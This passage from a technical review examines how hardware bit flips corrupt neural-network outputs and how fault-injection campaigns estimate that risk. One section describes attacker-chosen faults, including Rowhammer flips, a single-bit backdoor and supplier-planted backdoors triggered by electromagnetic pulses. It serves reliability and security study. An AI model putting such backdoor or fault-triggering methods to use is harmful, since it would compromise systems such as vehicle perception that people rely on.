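A number format's range has more influence than its number of bits on whether a fault changes the network's output. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats, which store numbers as integers with a binary point at an agreed place. One reaches about two million and the other only 32. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, 7.19% of faults in the arithmetic units changed the top answer with the wide format, compared with roughly 0.03% with the narrow one.

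Ordinary 32-bit floating point fell in between, at 0.38%, although it has a far wider range than either. This is probably because only a few of its bits control the scale, whereas most of the 21 integer bits in the wide fixed-point format are large enough to do harm.

Half precision, a 16-bit floating-point format, has five exponent bits. The bit flip that turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ in 32 bits produces only 32,768 in half precision. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), reports that the share of harmful faults fell with this format from 1.62% to 0.28% for NiN, another of the four classifiers, but only from 0.38% to 0.32% for AlexNet. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format, keeps the eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format and has fewer fraction bits, so the same flip produces 1.7 × 10³⁸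 again. Moving to 16 bits therefore does not in itself protect a network.

### What each layer does to the error

Suppose that one activation is wrong by an amount Δx when it enters a convolutional layer with 3 by 3 grids of weights. The layer produces several output maps, called channels, each with its own weights. It uses the wrong activation at nine positions in every channel, so with 64 channels up to 576 outputs change. Each changes by

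Δy = w × Δx

where w is the weight that connects the two values. After a second such layer the affected patch measures 5 by 5 positions, and after a third 7 by 7. Since most trained weights are well below 1, a small error tends to shrink while it spreads. An error of 10³⁸ remains enormous after any number of such steps.

Infinity and NaN spread even more reliably. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN. Infinity becomes NaN as soon as the network multiplies it by zero or adds it to an infinity of the opposite sign.

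Convolutional networks usually contain two kinds of step that remove errors. ReLU, the most common activation function in these networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Max pooling divides each map into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. Take a block with the correct values 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and corrupt the 0.3:

- If it becomes 0.5, pooling still selects 0.8 and the error disappears.
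- If it becomes −10³⁰, ReLU sets it to zero, pooling selects 0.8, and the error disappears.
- If it becomes 10³⁰, ReLU lets it through and pooling selects it, so the next layer never receives the correct 0.8.

ReLU and pooling remove many errors that make a value smaller, but large positive errors get through. In AlexNet with half-precision numbers, Li and colleagues found that these two steps masked 84% of faults on average before the last layer. Of the errors that reached the last layer, only about 5.5% changed the top answer. A test that compares every intermediate bit with a fault-free run would therefore flag many harmless errors.

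Normalisation layers rescale activations, and their effect on a corrupted value depends on the type of normalisation. AlexNet and the similar CaffeNet use local response normalisation after their first two convolutional layers. It divides each activation by a term that grows with the size of that activation and its neighbours, so a huge value increases its own divisor. Faults in those two layers rarely changed the network's answer, and the distance between faulty and correct activations dropped sharply after the first normalisation. In NiN and ConvNet, which have no such layers, the distance stayed roughly the same from layer to layer.

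This result applies less well to later convolutional networks, most of which use batch normalisation with averages stored during training. When the finished network runs, batch normalisation only multiplies each value by one constant and adds another, so it can't pull an outlier back towards the other values.

A classifier reports the class with the highest score, so an error affects the result only if it changes which class scores highest. Liu and colleagues count these ranked outputs, along with activation functions and pooling, among the main reasons neural networks tolerate faults. The layers just before the output offer less protection. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, so one wrong value reaches all the scores. Li and colleagues measured higher corruption rates in fully connected layers than in convolutional ones.

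Figures for classifiers don't apply directly to detectors, because a detector produces separate scores and coordinates for each of many candidate boxes in an image.

### Weights, activations and data reuse

In the 3 by 3 example, a wrong activation affects nine positions in every output channel, while a wrong weight affects only one channel but at every position where the layer applies it. On a map of 56 by 56 positions, that is up to 3,136 outputs, each wrong by Δw × x, where Δw is the error in the weight and x is the activation it multiplies at that position. The next convolution then mixes the damaged channel into all of its output channels. The weight also stays wrong for later images.

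Accelerators spread errors further by reusing data. Reading from main memory is slow and uses energy, so a chip uses each value in its on-chip buffers many times. If a bit flips in a buffer, every later read returns the wrong value. A flip in an arithmetic unit's own registers typically corrupts only one operation.

Li and colleagues measured the effect for Eyeriss, a research accelerator with published design details. For each network, they injected 3,000 faults into each type of buffer, with data in 16-bit fixed-point format. The table gives the share of faults that changed the network's top answer.

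| Network | Global buffer (activations) | Filter buffer (weights) | Image register (activations) | Partial-sum register |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 0.16% | 3.17% | 0.00% | 0.06% |
| CaffeNet | 0.07% | 2.87% | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| NiN | 0.03% | 4.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ConvNet | 69.70% | 66.37% | 70.90% | 27.98% |

For the first three networks, a bit flip in a stored weight was between 20 and 140 times as likely to change the answer as one in the global buffer. Stored weights were clearly more vulnerable, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the smallest percentages rest on very few events. With 3,000 injections, 0.03% is a single event. The image and partial-sum registers hold each value only briefly. An error in an image register affects one row of a feature map, and an error in a partial-sum register affects one addition.

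Li and colleagues explain ConvNet's extreme figures by its small depth (five layers, against eight or twelve in the others) and its lack of normalisation. It also chooses among only ten classes. But they also report that only the bits in the integer part of a fixed-point number are vulnerable. The sign and integer part together have six of the 16 bits in this format, which would limit the share of harmful random flips to 38%. The result is near 70%, so either flips in the fraction also changed the answer or something else in the experiment differed. The ConvNet row is therefore weak evidence about small networks in general.

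*Ares* (2018), a fault-injection framework by Reagen and colleagues, relates a network's accuracy to the rate of faults, whereas the Eyeriss figures give the probability that one fault changes one answer. Weights and activations can rank differently under the two measures. A network may have far more weight bits than activation bits, or the reverse, and the same fault rate per bit produces more faults in whichever has more bits.

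The timing of a bit flip also affects how much of the result it corrupts. *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* (Omland, Peng and colleagues, 2022) analyzes an accelerator that multiplies large matrices in small blocks and caches each input block for two consecutive uses. A flip in a cached block before the first use corrupts two blocks of the result, a flip between the uses corrupts one, and a flip after the second use has no effect. A permanent fault in the cache affects every block that passes through it.

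Omland and colleagues then simulated one random buffer flip per image in ResNet-50, using 24,800 images for each hardware design. Accuracy fell less when the hardware worked with smaller blocks, because each corrupted entry fed into fewer outputs. They warn against choosing a design on this basis alone, because smaller blocks require more multiplications, and estimating how long data would stay exposed in the buffers requires detailed knowledge of the circuit.

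### Early and late layers

In the original data from Li and colleagues, faults in later layers corrupted the output more often in AlexNet and CaffeNet, but the corruption rate was roughly flat across all twelve convolutional layers of NiN. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, normalisation protects the first two layers, and the last three are fully connected, which makes them more sensitive. NiN has neither normalisation nor fully connected layers. The data therefore only partly support the conclusion in their retrospective that faults in later layers are more likely to corrupt the output.

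Faults in early layers are more likely to have lasting effects. In AlexNet, 19% of faults in the first layer still altered some bits at the end of the network, compared with under 2% of faults in the fifth. Most of those altered bits were harmless. A fault in a late layer has fewer layers to spread through, but the values around it are also smaller. AlexNet's fault-free activations range from about −692 to 663 in the first layer and from about −6 to 16 in the last, so an error of 100 could go unnoticed in the first layer but would dominate the last.

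Other fault types can reverse the order. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Etim and Szefer disturbed a microcontroller's supply voltage. Disturbances while early layers were running caused more wrong classifications than disturbances during later ones. A designer who can protect only some layers therefore needs measurements from the actual network, under the expected type of fault, to choose which ones.

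### Do the findings carry over to transformers?

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks that were already old in 2017. Many newer systems, including most large language models, use transformers. These process a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and combine information across them with an operation called attention. Chai and colleagues tested six language models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They used NVBitFI, the instruction-level tool described earlier, on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, and counted any change in the generated tokens as corruption.

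The top exponent bit remained about as important in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, where flipping it silently corrupted the output in up to 23.4% and 24.2% of runs, respectively. For the low and middle bits that Chai and colleagues tested, the rate stayed below about 1.2%. If the untested bits behave like their neighbours, flipping a random bit would silently corrupt the output of these two model families in roughly 1% to 2% of runs. The retrospective on convolutional networks lists probabilities from about 0.1% to 1.6%, drawn from studies with different fault models. The two ranges are of the same order, even though Chai and colleagues used a much stricter definition of silent corruption.

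The instruction-level method also reveals memory-address errors, which injection into weights and activations cannot show. About 17% of flips in the low-order bits ended in a crash or another detected error, as did 26% of flips in the lowest bit. GPU registers hold memory addresses as well as network values, and an address that is off by one can be illegal. If the wrong address is legal, the program silently reads or writes the wrong data. Such address errors caused 11% of the silent corruptions that Chai and colleagues examined, and wrong numerical values caused the rest.

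Silent corruption or a detected error occurred in 21.7% of runs with one injected flip and 85.6% of runs with eight. If each flip acted independently, eight flips would cause one of these outcomes in 1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸, or 86%, of runs. The close match suggests that, at least in this range, flips in the same run act roughly independently.

Normalisation works differently in transformers. Layer normalisation, in its standard form, subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation, calculating both afresh each time. Suppose one of the 768 values in a GPT-2 token is corrupted to 10¹⁵. That value dominates the standard deviation, so normalisation reduces it to √767, or about 28, before the layer applies its learned scaling. The other 767 values all become about −0.036, and the token loses nearly all the information it carried. Transformers also have shortcut connections,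 which can carry the original corrupted value past the normalisation to later layers.

Chai and colleagues found that errors in a normalisation layer's output led to a wrong result in under 2% of cases, the lowest rate of any component. The rate was about 3% to 6% for attention and the fully connected blocks. The final layer, which scores the possible next tokens, was the most vulnerable, with a rate of over 18% in the smallest Qwen3 model. The last layers of the convolutional classifiers were similarly sensitive. The rate for normalisation covers only errors that arise in that layer and does not measure how well the layer corrects errors from elsewhere.

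The rise towards later layers did not carry over to these language models. In the larger Llama model, errors in the first layer were the most dangerous, at close to 30%, and the rate fell quickly after that. The smaller GPT-2 model had weak spots in its first two layers and again near the end. The larger GPT-2 model's weak spots were more widely spread, and the Qwen3 models had only a few isolated ones. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger models within a family had a lower overall failure rate under a single flip, but when Chai and colleagues looked at individual components, the larger Llama model was about 15% more vulnerable than the smaller one.

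Language models also store intermediate results from earlier tokens so that they don't have to recompute them for each new one. A corrupted activation in this store can affect everything the model generates afterwards, so it behaves more like a corrupted weight. An ordinary image detector starts afresh with every frame, so a corrupted activation affects only one frame.

These results are only indirect evidence for perception in a car. The models processed text, and because the experiments were slow, each task used a single example or passage. The small vision transformer in the circuit simulations by Tonetto and colleagues was only moderately more vulnerable than a convolutional classifier. The studies support applying the bit-position findings to transformers, but not the layer-by-layer findings.

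### Faults chosen by an attacker

The faults discussed so far strike at random, and the percentages are averages over many bits. We can infer almost nothing about the worst bit from such an average. Suppose a network has ten million 32-bit weights, and flipping exactly one of the 320 million bits would ruin every answer. A test with a million random flips would have about a 0.3% chance of including that bit, so it would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knew which bit to flip and could flip it would succeed every time.

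*Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), by Hong and colleagues, examined this gap for Rowhammer, an attack in which software flips bits in memory it has no permission to change. As Hommes and colleagues summarise the finding, most models have at least one parameter whose corruption lowers accuracy by more than 90%, and a single bit flip can be enough to cause this. In floating-point networks, flipping the top exponent bit causes serious damage in nearly half of the weights. An attacker needs to flip only one of these bits, which a random flip would hit about 1.6% of the time.

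A backdoor is harder to notice than a collapse in accuracy, because the network behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears and then gives the attacker's answer. In 2025 an attack called OneFlip inserted a backdoor into a network by flipping a single bit of its parameters. Most fault studies measure accuracy on ordinary images, which is a poor test for this kind of damage.

Integer weights make an attack harder, since no bit flip can turn one into a value like 10³⁸. Hommes and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Breier and colleagues in which 8-bit integers resisted a single electromagnetic fault better than floating-point numbers did. But Hommes and colleagues also list a Rowhammer attack on quantised networks, so integer weights don't rule out an attack.

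Hommes and colleagues used a physical fault to trigger a backdoor in a network. The attacker first plants the backdoor in the model, for example through a compromised supplier. The network classifies images correctly until an electromagnetic pulse or a supply voltage disturbance changes particular values during the calculation, and then it outputs the class the attacker chose. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a small microcontroller with two standard sets of simple images. Defences that look for suspicious patterns in the input cannot detect it, because the image is unaltered. The attack is less practical than one through software alone, because it requires access to the model before delivery and physical access to the device.

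A less precise disturbance can still do lasting damage. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) exposed a commercial vision accelerator to single electromagnetic pulses while it ran ResNet-18, ResNet-50 or VGG-11. At a sensitive spot on the chip, between 18% and 31% of pulses reduced accuracy from over 70% to under 5%. Another 12% to 40% made the device hang. Nobody knows how many bits each pulse changed, because the device's internal memory can't be read.

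The collapsed networks failed in two ways. Some assigned every image to the same class, with output values stuck at the limit of the number format. Others produced outputs in the normal range, so a check for extreme values would have missed them, but their predictions matched the intact network's on only about 23% of images. The calls to the device returned normally in both cases.

Kučerák and colleagues selected the spot because it produced many faults and few hangs, so their percentages do not predict how often natural disturbances would cause the same damage. Their results do show that an attacker with physical access can disable a network without a precise target or any knowledge of the weights. Pulses also corrupted a loaded model while the device was idle. A model corrupted this way would already have passed a start-up check, and the accelerator would misclassify nearly every image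 until someone reloaded the model.

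## Estimating how often a fault changes the output

The SDC probability is the share of faults that end in silent data corruption. Measuring it exactly would mean flipping every bit at every possible moment, for every image the network might process. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) counts about 3.5 billion possible fault sites in MobileNet, a compact image classifier. At one second per site, testing them all would take 111 years. Researchers therefore inject a random sample of faults and estimate the probability from the results.

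### How many injections a campaign needs

For a finite number of possible faults, the usual formula for the sample size is

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

- n is the number of faults to inject.
- N is the number of possible faults.
- e is the margin of error, for example 0.01 for one percentage point.
- t depends on the confidence level: 1.96 for 95% and about 2.58 for 99%.
- p is the expected share of faults that change the output.

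Its use in fault injection goes back to *Statistical Fault Injection*, a 2009 paper on integrated circuits. Until then, researchers usually injected random faults without working out how far off their results might be.

Nobody knows p before the campaign, since p is what the campaign should measure. The safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. When N is very large, the formula reduces to

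n = t² × p × (1 − p) / e² = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 9,604

The size of the network hardly affects how many faults need to be tested. Testing 9,604 of the stuck bits in Tiny YOLO on one image would take 32 minutes, while testing all of them would take three and a half years.

A margin of one percentage point is of little use for rare events, however. If the true SDC probability is 0.1%, the margin covers everything from zero to 1.1%. The actual results do narrow this down, because the formula assumed the worst case. A campaign of 9,604 injections would find about ten silent corruptions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.19%. But the upper end is still almost four times the lower one. To get within 10% of the true value, e has to be 0.0001:

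n = 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0001² ≈ 384,000

A campaign may also find no silent corruption. If the true probability is p, the chance of this in n injections is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. After 9,604 harmless injections, the SDC probability could still be as high as 0.03%. In the earlier example of a network with 320 million weight bits, up to about 960 bits could still ruin the output after a million harmless flips.

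These calculations also require the sample to cover a range of images. If a team injects all 384,000 faults while the network processes a single street scene, it gets a precise figure for that scene but learns little about others.

### Sampling by layer and by bit

Designers can't tell from a single average for the network which parts to protect. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues argue in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (2023) that a network-wide sample can't be used to rank layers or bits, because the sample-size formula assumes that every injected fault has the same chance of causing a failure. The sample is also too small in practice. At 99% confidence and a margin of error of one percentage point, the formula requires 16,625 faults for ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Only 27 of them fall in the first layer, fewer than one for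 each of the 32 bit positions, so the margin of error for that layer can be as wide as 25 points.

The remedy is to apply the formula separately to each layer, or to each bit position within each layer. This is stratified sampling, which *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) had already studied for fault-tolerant computers. The number of fault injections needed rises quickly with the level of detail, as the figures for permanent faults in the weights of two classifiers show.

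| Sampling scheme | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | 16,625 | 16,639 |
| Each layer | 307,650 | 838,988 |
| Each bit position in each layer, p = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 14,894,400 |
| Each bit position in each layer, p estimated from the weights | 207,837 | 778,951 |
| All possible faults | 17,174,144 | 141,029,376 |

For the scheme in the fourth row, Ruospo and colleagues calculate how much a flip in each bit position changes the weights on average. They set p close to zero for positions where the change is small and to 0.5 where it is largest. A flip in the lowest fraction bit almost never matters, so a few tests suffice there. They report that their results agreed with those of exhaustive campaigns, which took 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 days for MobileNetV2.

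The saving depends on an accurate guess of p before the test. If a bit position assumed to be harmless is in fact dangerous, its sample will be too small for the stated margin of error. As written, the formula sets p to exactly zero for the position with the smallest average change, so that position would get no injections.

### TreeFI: sampling by value

The damage from a flip also depends on the number it hits: flipping the top exponent bit makes 0.5 enormous but shrinks 3.0 to almost nothing. A sample that treats both numbers alike wastes many injections. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, group the values in each layer before choosing where to inject:

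1. They run the network without faults and record how often each value occurs. For weights, they read the values directly from the model.
2. For each layer and bit position, a regression tree splits the range of values into intervals within which a flip has a similar effect on the number. A regression tree is a simple statistical model that repeatedly divides data at the most informative point. It produced at most about 15 intervals here.
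3. Each interval gets a risk score between 0 and 1, based on how much the flip changes the number.
4. The method divides the injections among the intervals, runs them and records how often the network's top answer changes.
5. It combines the results, weighting each interval by how often its values occur.

The risk score r for an interval is

r = σ(s × (d − log₁₀(γ × a_max)))

Here d is the average change on a logarithmic scale, and a_max is the largest value in the layer without faults. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, s sets its steepness, and γ is an adjustable multiplier. The score passes 0.5 when the change exceeds γ times the layer's largest normal value. If W is the share of values in the interval, the number of injections there is proportional to

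W × √(r × (1 − r))

The square root is largest at r = 0.5, so most injections go to common values for which the outcome is hard to predict. The final weighting corrects for this uneven allocation. Suppose 90% of values lie in an interval where flips never change the answer, and the other 10% lie in an interval where flips change it 40% of the time. The weighted estimate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. An unweighted average of the two intervals would give 20%.

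Bires and colleagues tested the method on two convolutional classifiers, ResNet8 and RepVGG-A0, and on three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT. They aimed for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence. Their baseline was Ruospo and colleagues' sampling method, with p estimated from the data.

| Network | Faults in | Baseline injections | TreeFI injections | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
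| ResNet8 | Activations | 740,354 | 34,934 | 21 times |
| RepVGG-A0 | Activations | 1,812,919 | 103,552 | 18 times |
| DeiT-Tiny | Activations | 1,664,695 | 34,816 | 48 times |
| DeiT-Small | Activations | 1,749,489 | 24,254 | 72 times |
| DeiT-Base | Activations | 1,781,928 | 26,970 | 66 times |
| ResNet8 | Weights | 753,050 | 79,426 | 9 times |
| RepVGG-A0, 10 layers | Weights | 1,108,540 | 62,063 | 18 times |
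| DeiT-Tiny, 6 layers | Weights | 310,446 | 48,465 | 6 times |

For ResNet8 activations, the campaign took 28 minutes instead of 7 hours and 13 minutes. The researchers could test every fault only in this case, using 5,000 images. TreeFI's average error stayed within the one-point margin and was smaller than the baseline's in the most vulnerable layers and bits. For weights, where they had no exhaustive results, TreeFI's estimates differed from those of two larger sampling campaigns by an average of at most 0.044 points.

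There is less evidence for transformers. The 72-fold saving is based on planned sample sizes because the baseline took over 111 hours for just the first three layers of DeiT-Tiny. TreeFI showed similar trends on those layers, but nobody has checked its estimates for the complete transformer. Reweighting the baseline's estimates by how often the values occur made them match TreeFI's, so at least part of the gain in accuracy comes from a correction that other sampling methods could adopt.

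The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the settings s and γ. On ResNet8, 60 of 88 combinations kept every layer and bit position within one point of the exhaustive result. All combinations with s up to 3 met this margin, but most with s of 16 or more did not, because a steep curve pushes the scores towards 0 or 1 and leaves some intervals with too few injections. The default of s = 2 looks safe for ResNet8, but another network could need a different value. A margin of one point is also coarse for a bit position that fails once in a thousand flips.

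### Searching for critical bits with BinFI

Sampling estimates how common harmful bits are but leaves most of them unidentified, and a designer who wants to protect individual bits needs a list of them. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) finds these bits with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search.

BinFI uses a binary search to find the boundary between an activation's harmless bits and its critical bits, which change the output when flipped. It starts with the bits that are currently 0 and flips the middle one. If the output changes, BinFI treats the higher 0 bits as critical too, without testing them, and searches the lower ones. If the output stays the same, it treats the lower 0 bits as harmless, again without testing them, and searches the higher ones. It finds the boundary after a few flips, then repeats the search for the bits that are 1, because flipping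 those changes the number in the opposite direction.

The search works only if a larger error in the activation causes an error at least as large in the output. Mathematicians call this property monotonicity. Convolution, ReLU, max pooling and batch normalisation have it when one considers them separately, but a combination may not. Chen and colleagues give the example of an error x that reaches the output by two routes:

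100 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

An error of 0.5 changes this result by −0.5, but a larger error of 1.01 changes it by only −0.01 because its effects nearly cancel out. Networks with shortcut connections, such as ResNet, can behave like this, so Chen and colleagues call them approximately monotonic. Local response normalisation and some activation functions, such as Swish, violate the property. The normalisation in transformers also makes each result depend on the other values, which is a reason to retest the assumption before using BinFI on them.

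In tests that included two steering networks and a traffic-sign classifier, BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits, and 99.63% of the bits it reported were critical. The tests used fixed-point numbers, ten inputs per network, and a version of AlexNet without local response normalisation. A bit that is harmless for the ten inputs tested may be critical for other inputs.

Computing time is the bigger obstacle. BinFI needed about 20% of the time of an exhaustive test. For a single operation in VGG16, a large classifier, Chen and colleagues estimate that exhaustive testing with one image would take more than 276,000 hours. A fifth of that is still over six years, so they tested only the first 100 values. A random sample is much faster when only the average SDC probability is needed.

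### Calculating vulnerable ranges with DeepVigor

*HarDNN* (2020) distinguishes fault injection from analytical methods, which estimate vulnerability from a model of how errors spread. *DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. It calculates how large an error in each activation must be to change the network's answer.

In a network with two classes, an error δ in one activation shifts both scores. If the first class has the higher score, the answer changes once the second overtakes it. In an example from Ahmadilivani and colleagues, this happens when δ is below −5.39, so a fault in that activation is critical if it lowers the value by more than 5.39 and harmless for this image otherwise.

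For a real network, the method first adds a large error, plus or minus 10,000, to an activation and calculates the gradient to see how the class scores respond to a further change. If the gradient is zero for more than 98% of images, the method skips that activation. Otherwise it searches for the smallest positive and negative errors that change the answer. It then merges the results for all images into three ranges of errors: those harmless for every image, those critical for every image, and those whose effect depends on the image. To assess a bit flip, the method only has to calculate how much the flip changes the activation and look up the range that change falls in. The share of vulnerable bits gives a vulnerability factor for a layer, an activation or a bit position.

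Ahmadilivani and colleagues compared these predictions with random bit flips in six small to medium-sized classifiers. On images not used in the analysis, more than 99.9% of the faults predicted to be harmless were harmless, and more than 99.9% of those predicted to be critical changed the answer. The ranges describe the size of an error rather than a particular bit, so they also apply when a fault changes several bits of the same value.

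The ranges don't apply when a fault corrupts several activations at once, because the method calculates each range with all the other activations intact. Two errors that are each harmless could together change the answer, and the GPU faults described earlier often corrupt a whole row or block. The method also looks for only one threshold in each direction, so, like BinFI, it can fail when a larger error does less damage than a smaller one. For an object detector, which outputs many boxes and has no single top class, the method would need a new definition of a critical error and a new test.

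DeepVigor needs about nine runs of the network per activation, 3.5 times fewer than flipping each of the 32 bits. A layer with 100,000 activations therefore needs about 900,000 runs. This is reasonable for a detailed map of the layer, but too many if only the average matters.

### Resiliency Accuracy

The measures described so far are based on whether a fault changes the output. Tyagi and colleagues instead measure Resiliency Accuracy (RA), the expected accuracy of a network given that one transient fault has occurred. For example, a network that classifies 90% of images correctly without faults might have an RA of 85%.

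The common way to calculate it is to flip random bits in weights and activations, measure the accuracy each time and take the average:

RA = (1/N) × ΣA(j)

N is the number of bits in the weights and activations, and A(j) is the accuracy with a fault at bit j. Tyagi and colleagues argue that this formula is wrong in two ways. First, the values of A(j) are inaccurate because software tools omit the control registers and corrupt every output that uses a flipped weight. They correct this with the method of He and colleagues, described earlier. Second, the formula gives every bit the same probability of a fault, although a real chip keeps some values in its registers much longer than others.

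They explain the second error with a grid that has one row for each flip-flop and one column for each clock cycle. A particle strike is like a pin dropped on the grid at random. A value that stays in a register for 16 cycles occupies 16 squares, so the pin is 16 times as likely to hit it as a value that stays for one cycle. If all flip-flops are equally sensitive and always in use, the probability that a fault hits a particular weight is

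p(j) = (layer's share of the run time) × (weight registers' share of all flip-flops) / (number of weights in the layer)

Suppose weight registers make up 30% of the flip-flops. An early layer with 1,000 weights takes 10% of the run time, and a late layer with 100,000 weights takes 1%. The probability that a fault hits a given weight is then 0.1 × 0.3 / 1,000, or 3 × 10⁻⁵, in the early layer and 3 × 10⁻⁸ in the late layer. The usual method assigns both weights the same probability, although the early one is 1,000 times as likely to be hit. In YOLOv3, a weight in the first convolutional layer was about 60 times as likely to be hit as one in the twelfth.

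The corrected formula weights each accuracy by its probability:

RA = Σ p(j) × A(j)

The correction makes a large difference on NVDLA. The estimated drop in AlexNet's accuracy from a transient fault was 0.7% with the usual method and 11.4% with the corrected one. For YOLOv3, the estimated drop in mean average precision, a common accuracy score for detectors, rose from 1.2 to 8.2 points.

Most of this drop comes from the control registers, not from the new probabilities for weights and activations. Global control makes up 11.3% of NVDLA's flip-flops, and faults there usually crash the accelerator, which counts as zero accuracy. That alone would remove about 11% of the accuracy, nearly the whole drop for AlexNet. When Tyagi and colleagues assumed that global control never fails, the corrected RA was slightly higher than the usual estimate. The old formula therefore overestimates RA for the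 whole chip but slightly underestimates it for faults in the network's data. The probabilities still matter once control registers are included, because treating every site as equally likely gives these registers too much weight and makes RA too low.

To check the formula, the researchers simulated all 2.6 billion possible faults in one small layer on a systolic array, and random samples of faults in layers of other networks. The calculated and simulated fault probabilities agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.9998. The researchers also compared calculated and simulated RA for two complete classifiers, using 20 images. The simulated chip used only 26% to 37% of its capacity, and a fault in an idle register does no harm. Estimates that accounted for this were within 1.6% of the simulation, while those that assumed full use put RA 4% to 6% too low. The drops for AlexNet and YOLOv3 were calculated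 assuming full use, so they are probably too large.

As a safety measure, RA doesn't distinguish a detectable crash from a silent error, and it averages over mild and severe faults. For example, a network with 90% accuracy has an RA of 89.1% if 1% of faults reduce its accuracy to zero and the rest are harmless, but also if every fault lowers its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Tyagi and colleagues found that RA correlated strongly with the failure rate across ten networks when they counted any accuracy loss over 20% as a failure (−0.90), but much less strongly with a threshold of 40% (−0.53).

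The formula also assumes that a layer reuses all values of the same type equally often. Tyagi and colleagues point out that this isn't true of networks that process point clouds, the kind of data a car's lidar produces.

### Importance sampling

Even when p(j) is known, nobody can measure A(j) for billions of sites. Tyagi and colleagues instead draw a sample in which some sites are more likely to appear than others, and correct for this by weighting each result by p(j)/q(j), where q(j) is the probability of drawing site j. The average of the weighted results estimates RA.

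A good choice of q gives a reliable estimate from few samples. With uniform sampling, a few likely sites get very large weights, and after several thousand samples the estimated accuracy of three larger networks was still above 100%. Drawing sites in proportion to p(j) worked much better. The estimates converged even faster when q also included a rough guess at the accuracy lost to a fault in each bit position: 15% for the top exponent bit, 8% for each of the next four and none for the rest. A poor guess slows convergence but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as every site that contributes to the result can be selected.

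The same idea can help with rare silent corruption. Suppose the SDC probability is 0.1% and all the harmful flips are in the top exponent bit, one of 32. Flips in that bit then cause SDC 3.2% of the time. If half the injections go there, about 23,000 in total are enough for a 10% relative margin, instead of 384,000. But if some harmful flips are in bits that are seldom tested, the campaign may miss them entirely and produce an interval that is too narrow.

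### Sampling error and model error

These margins and confidence levels describe sampling error, the difference between the sample and a test of every fault in the fault model. They don't include model error, the difference between the fault model and what happens in the chip. Bires and colleagues say that their method assumes single-bit flips in software and doesn't address how realistic this model is. An exhaustive campaign eliminates sampling error but has the same model error as a small one.

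The comparison by Tonetto and colleagues shows how much larger the model error can be than the sampling error. A million software flips at their average rate of 2.98% would give a 95% interval of about 2.95% to 3.01%, far above the 0.55% from the simulated circuit. With 9,604 injections into that circuit, the interval would be about 0.40% to 0.70%. This is much less precise, but it is the better estimate for the part of the chip that the simulation covers.

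## Converting corruption probability into failures per hour

An SDC probability describes what happens once a fault has struck. Safety integrity levels limit dangerous failures per hour, so an engineer also needs to know how often faults strike. For one component, such as a buffer, the calculation is

SDC rate = raw fault rate per bit × number of bits × SDC probability

The fault rate per bit times the number of bits gives the faults per hour in the whole component. Rates of rare, independent events add up, so the rate for a chip is the sum over its components:

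FIT = Σ (R × S × P)

R is the raw fault rate in FIT per megabit, S is the component's size in megabits, and P is its SDC probability. Each component needs its own P because the probability varies between components, as it did between the Eyeriss buffers.

The following example uses assumed figures for a memory that holds a network's weights.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw faults | 32 Mbit × 100 FIT per Mbit | 3,200 FIT |
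| Silent corruptions without protection | 3,200 FIT × 2% | 64 FIT |
| Silent corruptions if error correction handles 99% of faults | 64 FIT × 1% | 0.64 FIT |

A single car would have to run continuously for about 36 years to have one raw fault. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would have about three raw faults a day in total. This fleet would have a silent corruption roughly every 16 days without error correction, and about every four years with it.

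The last step assumes that faults that escape correction are no more harmful than the rest. They may well be more harmful, since common codes repair one flipped bit per stored word and fail when a particle flips several. If the escaped faults changed the output 20% of the time instead of 2%, the result would be 6.4 FIT. In the beam tests described earlier, the silent corruptions that remained with ECC on were much more likely to change the detections, which gives some reason for concern.

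### The architectural vulnerability factor

Computer architects use a similar quantity called the architectural vulnerability factor (AVF). A Texas Instruments white paper by Rajaram, *Understanding Functional Safety FIT Base Failure Rate Estimates*, defines it as the probability that a soft error in part of a design causes a visible error in the final output. A soft error is a transient fault such as a particle-induced bit flip.

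The AVF covers every fault in the structure, including those that strike while it is empty or holds data that nothing will read again. Li and colleagues define SDC probability more narrowly, as the probability of corruption given that the fault has reached a state the program can see. If silent corruption is the only visible error that counts, the two are related by

AVF = share of faults that hit data still in use × SDC probability for those faults

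Suppose the memory in the example holds needed data only 40% of the time, and the 2% corruption probability applies only to faults in that data. The AVF is then 0.8%, and the unprotected rate is 25.6 FIT instead of 64. But if the researchers injected faults at random times, the 2% already accounts for idle time, and multiplying it by 40% would understate the failure rate.

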